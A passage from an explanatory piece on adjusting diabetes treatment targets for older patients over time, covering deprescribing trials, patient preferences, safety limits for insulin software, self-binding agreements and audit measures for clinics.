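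The whole difference came from patients aged 75 or over, among whom 39% stopped a drug in one group and 13% in the other. About 18% of younger patients stopped one in both groups. Average HbA1c stayed about the same in the two groups. In the six months after the trial, five patients in usual care and none in the pharmacist's group needed emergency or hospital treatment for hypoglycaemia. After a year the counts were six and one, a difference that could be due to chance. Gilliam and colleagues measured whether prescriptions became safer. They didn't measure whether patients preferred them, so the trial supports phoning patients but doesn't show that the calls brought treatment closer to what they wanted.

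There is still little evidence on the long-term effects of reducing diabetes treatment. *A deprescribing programme aimed to optimise blood glucose-lowering medication in older people* describes the Dutch OMED2 trial, which aims to recruit 406 overtreated patients aged 70 or over from 86 practices. A computer tool searches the practices' records for possible candidates. Staff in half the practices learn how to reduce treatment and discuss it with patients, and the trial will compare complications between their patients and those in the other practices.

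### Why a looser goal can sound wrong

Those discussions can go badly if the clinician only repeats the guideline's reasons. Schoenborn, Crossnohere and colleagues, in *Patient Perceptions of Diabetes Guideline Frameworks for Individualizing Glycemic Targets*, surveyed 818 Americans aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes in the winter of 2018–19. Guidelines favour looser targets for people who have had diabetes for a long time, already have complications, or have several other illnesses. Most respondents thought such patients needed *more* aggressive treatment (60%, 76% and 68%, respectively), which is a natural view if one expects sicker people to get more medicine. *Minimising harms of tight glycaemic control in older patients* warns that some patients regard a looser target as "giving up".

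Schoenborn and colleagues also asked half the respondents about adding a drug for an imaginary patient and half about stopping one. Each of the seven reasons for adding a drug convinced 46–63% of people. The reasons for stopping convinced far fewer, from 38% for a high chance of side effects to 8% for the effort of managing diabetes, and 47% rejected all seven. The imaginary patients had different HbA1c levels, so the two cases weren't exact opposites. Still, Joan's reason for wanting less treatment persuaded the fewest people, and she may expect her doctor to dismiss it.

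Of the respondents, 88% said they would stop one of their diabetes drugs if their doctor recommended it, but only 24% had ever received such a recommendation. A patient who agrees to stop a drug may therefore be showing trust in the doctor more than a preference. The clinician should ask what the patient wants from treatment before recommending anything, then explain that a plan that is right at age 50 can be too risky at 75.

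### Triggers for a new question

*Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* recommends measuring glucose control at least twice a year, and more often after a change of treatment, severe hypoglycemia or a change in health. It also recommends reassessing the patient's glucose goal, but gives no interval. Both recommendations rest on expert opinion.

Diabetes education offers a useful model. *Content Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Diabetes Self-Management Support Tool* notes that US standards set four critical times for structured support: diagnosis, the yearly review or a missed treatment goal, a new complicating factor, and a move to a different stage of life or care. The table applies the same approach to preferences. Nobody has tested the table's intervals, so they are only starting points.

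| Trigger | What may have changed | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A year since the last answer | Many small things, none of them an event | At the yearly visit |
| New complication | A distant risk has become real | Within a month, once she understands the result |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | Fear of lows, which may fade or last | Make treatment safe at once, ask within two weeks, and ask again at three months |
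| New drug or device | She can judge it from experience | Before starting and after three months |
| Skipped doses | Cost, side effects, forgetfulness, low mood or a new aim | Within two weeks |
| Bereavement | Her mood, and the help she has at home | Within a month, putting off lasting changes if that is safe |
| Frailty | The balance of benefit and harm, and perhaps her aims | At a prompt review of all her medicines |

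Frailty develops gradually, so its onset is hard to date. *Practical Considerations in the Management of Frail Older People with Diabetes* lists more definite signs that treatment may need reducing: unintended weight loss, HbA1c below 7% and repeated episodes of low blood sugar. Sinclair and colleagues add difficulty in coping with a complicated regimen. Software can monitor most of these signs, but it will miss a bereavement unless somebody reports it.

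A person, rather than the software, should usually ask the question. *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management* (Martini, Dhaliwal and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed 48 New Zealand adults with diabetes. Respondents rated AI highly for interpreting readings (4.4 out of 5). For talking about their circumstances, goals and values, 48% preferred a health professional and 19% preferred AI. For treatment decisions, the figures were 35% and 19%. The sample was small and more than half were aged 26 to 45, so older patients may differ. It is reasonable for the software to detect the trigger and for a nurse or pharmacist to have the conversation.

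### Expiry dates

As before, the record should include the wording of the question and the patient's circumstances. It should also include her reason in her own words, the change that followed, and the date the answer expires.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, suggest that agents also label each belief about a person as tentative or confirmed. They based their design for agents that work over many sessions on about 40 earlier studies, but have not tested it on patients. If Joan's app infers from three skipped doses that she dislikes injections, it should store that as a guess and ask her whether it is right. Lin and colleagues point out that current systems often adapt their advice to recent behaviour without revisiting the preferences they inferred at the start.

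A rough calculation suggests how long an answer lasts. In the Dutch trial of check-up schedules, 76.6–86.6% of patients with a firm preference still held it after eighteen months. If they went on changing at that rate, the share after three years would be

0.766² = 0.59 to 0.866² = 0.75

Some of those changes were probably noise, and people may hold to a glucose target more firmly than to a schedule. Even so, a clinic shouldn't rely on a three-year-old answer. A sensible limit is one year for a patient in stable health, six months for a frail patient, and three months for an answer the patient gave during a crisis or in the first weeks of a new treatment.

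When a patient's answer expires, the software can keep the existing target and go on adjusting the dose, including reducing it for safety. It should not return to the factory setting, because that would replace an old preference with none. Until someone has asked the patient again, it also should not tighten the target, raise the maximum dose or propose another drug to reach that target.

### Acting on a changed answer

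How quickly a clinic should act on a patient's answer depends on how long the effects would last if the answer turned out to be wrong. The clinic can change an alarm setting or loosen a target slightly on the day the patient asks. Three months at an HbA1c of 8% will make little difference to damage that builds up over decades, and she can return to a target of 7% whenever she likes.

Each quarter at 8% is reversible, but she can't recover all the protection she goes without over ten years. Even a small change therefore needs an end date, when somebody asks whether to continue, so that a trial doesn't become permanent by default.

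The clinic should confirm a patient's answer before taking some steps, such as stopping a drug that protects the heart or kidneys, or giving up a pump that an insurer may not replace. It should repeat the question after a couple of weeks and check the patient's beliefs and mood, as it would for any surprising answer. If a patient asks for stricter control, the clinic should raise the insulin dose in small steps, however sure the patient is, because more insulin can cause severely low blood sugar the same night.

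### Joan asks to stop insulin

Some months after her doctor loosens the pump's target, Joan, still 65, asks to stop insulin altogether. She could mean several different things by this. She may be tired of the alarms, the arithmetic or wearing the device, or she may not want the injections she would need instead.

Joan's doctor first has to find out whether she can live safely without insulin. Some adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes actually have a slow form of type 1, and they would become dangerously ill without it. A blood test for C-peptide, which the pancreas releases along with its own insulin, shows how much insulin she still makes. In the review *Medication De-escalation in Type 2 Diabetes*, Oraibi (2026) reports that patients are more likely to manage on less insulin if their pancreas still works fairly well and they have not had diabetes for long. Joan has had it for twenty years,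 so her chances of stopping insulin completely are not good.

When the doctor asks Joan what bothers her most, she names the alarms and counting carbohydrates. One injection of long-acting insulin a day would remove the counting and most of the alarms. Oraibi describes this kind of simplification as a common strategy that can maintain glucose control in selected patients. The change may give Joan most of what she wants, and she can start soon because she can easily return to the pump.

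If she still wants to stop insulin after that, and her C-peptide result allows it, the plan could run as follows:

1. Keep her other drugs the same, so that any change in glucose has one likely cause.
2. Reduce the long-acting insulin in steps, with a clinician checking her readings every few days at first.
3. Agree beforehand on a point for restarting, such as an HbA1c above 9%, constant thirst or unexplained weight loss.
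4. Name the person who will act when she reaches it. Oraibi warns that clinicians can be slow to increase treatment again after a reduction.
5. Show her the results at three months and ask whether she wants to carry on.

The review by Oraibi favours withdrawing drugs one at a time, starting with insulin and sulfonylureas. *Minimising harms of tight glycaemic control in older patients* notes that no randomised trial has identified a best method, so the details are for Joan and her doctor to settle.

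#### Limits that her preference does not change

Joan's preferences should not override a few safety limits on the software:

- It must not stop all her insulin until a clinician has confirmed that she can do without it.
- It must cut or suspend insulin when her glucose is falling towards a low, whatever target she has chosen.
- If she spends more than 1% of the day below 70 mg/dL, the ADA's limit for older adults, it must alert a clinician to change the treatment.
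- It must send her for urgent care if she shows signs of ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. If she takes an SGLT-2 inhibitor, this can happen even when her glucose looks nearly normal, so her doctor should review that drug before reducing the insulin.

These limits restrict what the program does and what her doctor will help with, but they do not permit anyone to give Joan insulin against her will. If she takes the pump off tonight, knowing the danger, the clinic should warn her plainly, arrange monitoring, keep treating her in other ways and make it easy to restart.

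### Asking the system to resist a lapse

Suppose Joan settles on the single evening injection, then finds that she skips it when she is tired, and asks her app not to let her. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some people with bipolar disorder write such contracts, asking to be treated in a future episode even if they refuse treatment at the time.

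The psychiatrist George Ainslie offered an explanation of lapses that supports such agreements. In his account, people discount rewards steeply over short delays, and a reward of size A that is D days away feels worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

Let *k* be 0.1. Skipping the injection brings relief worth 4 that evening, and taking it brings a benefit worth 10, which arrives twenty days later. A week beforehand, the relief feels worth 4 / 1.7 = 2.4 and the benefit 10 / 3.7 = 2.7, so Joan intends to inject. On the evening itself, the relief feels worth 4 and the benefit 10 / 3 = 3.3, so she skips, although her underlying values have not changed. The agreement helps her do what she prefers except when the injection is close.

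This also lets the clinic distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, by asking her on a calm morning about *next* month's injections. If she would rather skip those too, she no longer wants the treatment, and holding her to the agreement would enforce a preference she has given up.

The main objection is that Joan at 65 has no special authority over Joan at 66. The agreement treats her judgement when tired as mistaken, but a tired person may be the best judge of how tiring the treatment is. The comparison with psychiatric agreements is also weak, because those are meant for episodes in which illness distorts the person's judgement, often badly enough to remove capacity, whereas Joan is only fed up. A capable patient can withdraw consent at any time, so her earlier signature can't authorise an injection she now refuses.

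There is also the practical objection that a person who wants less insulin may have a reason that isn't in the software's data, such as having been sick and unable to eat. A program that resisted her request could cause a severe low. No agreement should delay a reduction in insulin or the treatment of a low.

Milder designs keep much of the benefit:

| Design | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
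| Reminder | The app shows her own earlier reason once, such as "I want to see my grandchildren grow up" | Repetition turns it into nagging or a scare |
| Waiting period | A lasting change to the target takes effect after three days unless she cancels it | It delays a considered choice |
| Chosen person | The app offers to call someone she has named | She may feel watched |
| Lock | She cannot change the setting | It overrides a valid refusal |

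A clinic should rule out the lock. For the others, Joan should write the agreement herself, say which lapses it covers, and be able to cancel it. It should expire within a year, like any other answer. Lin and colleagues point out that always deferring can overburden an exhausted patient and always directing her can wear away her independence. Nobody appears to have tested such agreements in insulin software, so a company that offers them should compare how patients feel about them before and after a lapse.

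### Changing wishes about automation

Joan's preference about how much the software decides is separate from her preference about how strictly it controls her glucose. She might want a loose target and let the software make all the decisions, or want a strict target and decide every dose herself.

*How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?* (Kim, Vegt and colleagues, 2024) studied such wishes in pregnancy care. The study presented 27 women who had recently been pregnant with a fictional story about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The women could refuse AI or choose a calculator that answered questions, an adviser that recommended an option, or a virtual doctor that decided for them. They chose once for a decision about a food supplement and again for a much riskier one, whether to deliver the baby early.

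Eighteen of the 27 participants chose a different level the second time. Ten wanted the AI to do more when the stakes were high, because they feared missing the best option, and eight wanted it to do less. A designer therefore can't assume that patients want either more or less human control over riskier decisions. Most participants wanted a health professional involved whatever the AI did.

Experience also seemed to affect their choices. All 11 women with previous complications used AI for both decisions, while 6 of the 16 others refused it at least once. One woman who had had diabetes in pregnancy wanted the virtual doctor for the supplement decision so that she could stop thinking about the problem. Two women who distrusted the technology at first changed their minds after trying it. Another said she would stop using it after a single piece of wrong advice.

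All this happened within one imaginary story, so it only suggests how preferences might change over years. Kim and colleagues still make a reasonable case for regularly asking patients how much help they want. Natural times to ask Joan are after a dosing error, after a new complication, and when an update lets the software do more than she agreed to. The company should not assume that consent to a calculator covers functions added later.

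### What failure looks like in the records

An auditor can find most failures without knowing what patients want. The clearest sign is a target that has stayed the same for years with no record that anyone asked the patient about it. Another is a regimen that stayed the same after a stroke or a long hospital stay. Repeated overrides and dismissed questions suggest that patients have given up on being heard or that the questions are badly written.

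| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Current answers | Patients whose answer has not expired, divided by all patients |
| Questions after events | Severe lows, hospital stays and new complications followed by a recorded question within 30 days, divided by all such events |
| No change after illness | Patients with the same target and drugs a year after a major illness, divided by all who had one |
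| One-way overrides | Patients who changed at least nine of their last ten overridden doses in the same direction, divided by all with ten overrides |
| Dismissed questions | Questions closed without an answer, divided by questions shown |
| Requests acted on | Requests that led within 30 days to a change or a written reason for refusing, divided by all requests |
| Missed restarts | Patients past their agreed restart point with no contact within two weeks, divided by all past that point |

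For the third measure, Asiri and colleagues' method works well with ordinary pharmacy data. They compared prescriptions on the same date each year, counting anything the pharmacy supplied within 45 days of that date. Their method ignores dose changes, so an auditor should add those where the records are good enough, and should treat an unchanged regimen only as a reason to look further.

The override measure separates a pattern from random corrections. If Joan were equally likely to raise or lower a dose, she would lower at least nine out of ten only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). The pattern alone doesn't show why she lowers her doses, so somebody should call her and ask.

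The second measure depends on the clinic recording events. Of the 191 patients whom Gilliam and colleagues analysed, 94 had needed emergency or hospital care for hypoglycaemia in the previous year. Only 31 had hypoglycaemia on the problem list in their records, so the list covered at most a third of the 94. An auditor should therefore count events from hospital data.

Standard measures of overtreatment are also useful, but clinics should report them alongside what patients want. Weise, Oelschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Potential overtreatment in elderly patients with diabetes mellitus*, flag people aged 70 or over who take glucose-lowering drugs and have an HbA1c below 6.5%, and count those aged 80 or over among the overtreated. A clinic should report separately how many of these patients chose strict control after hearing the risks, how many asked for less strict control, and how many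 were never asked. It should also split the requests measure into requests for more treatment and requests for less, to show whether the clinic acts faster on one kind.

Any of these measures can improve on paper while nothing changes for patients, for example if staff just tick a box marked "preferences reviewed". An auditor can check for this by counting how often a review changes anything. If about one patient in ten changes her mind each year, the chance that 50 yearly reviews would find no change is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A clinic with that record is probably not asking patients what they want. The auditor can then phone twenty patients, ask them what target they are on and who chose it, and compare their answers with the file.
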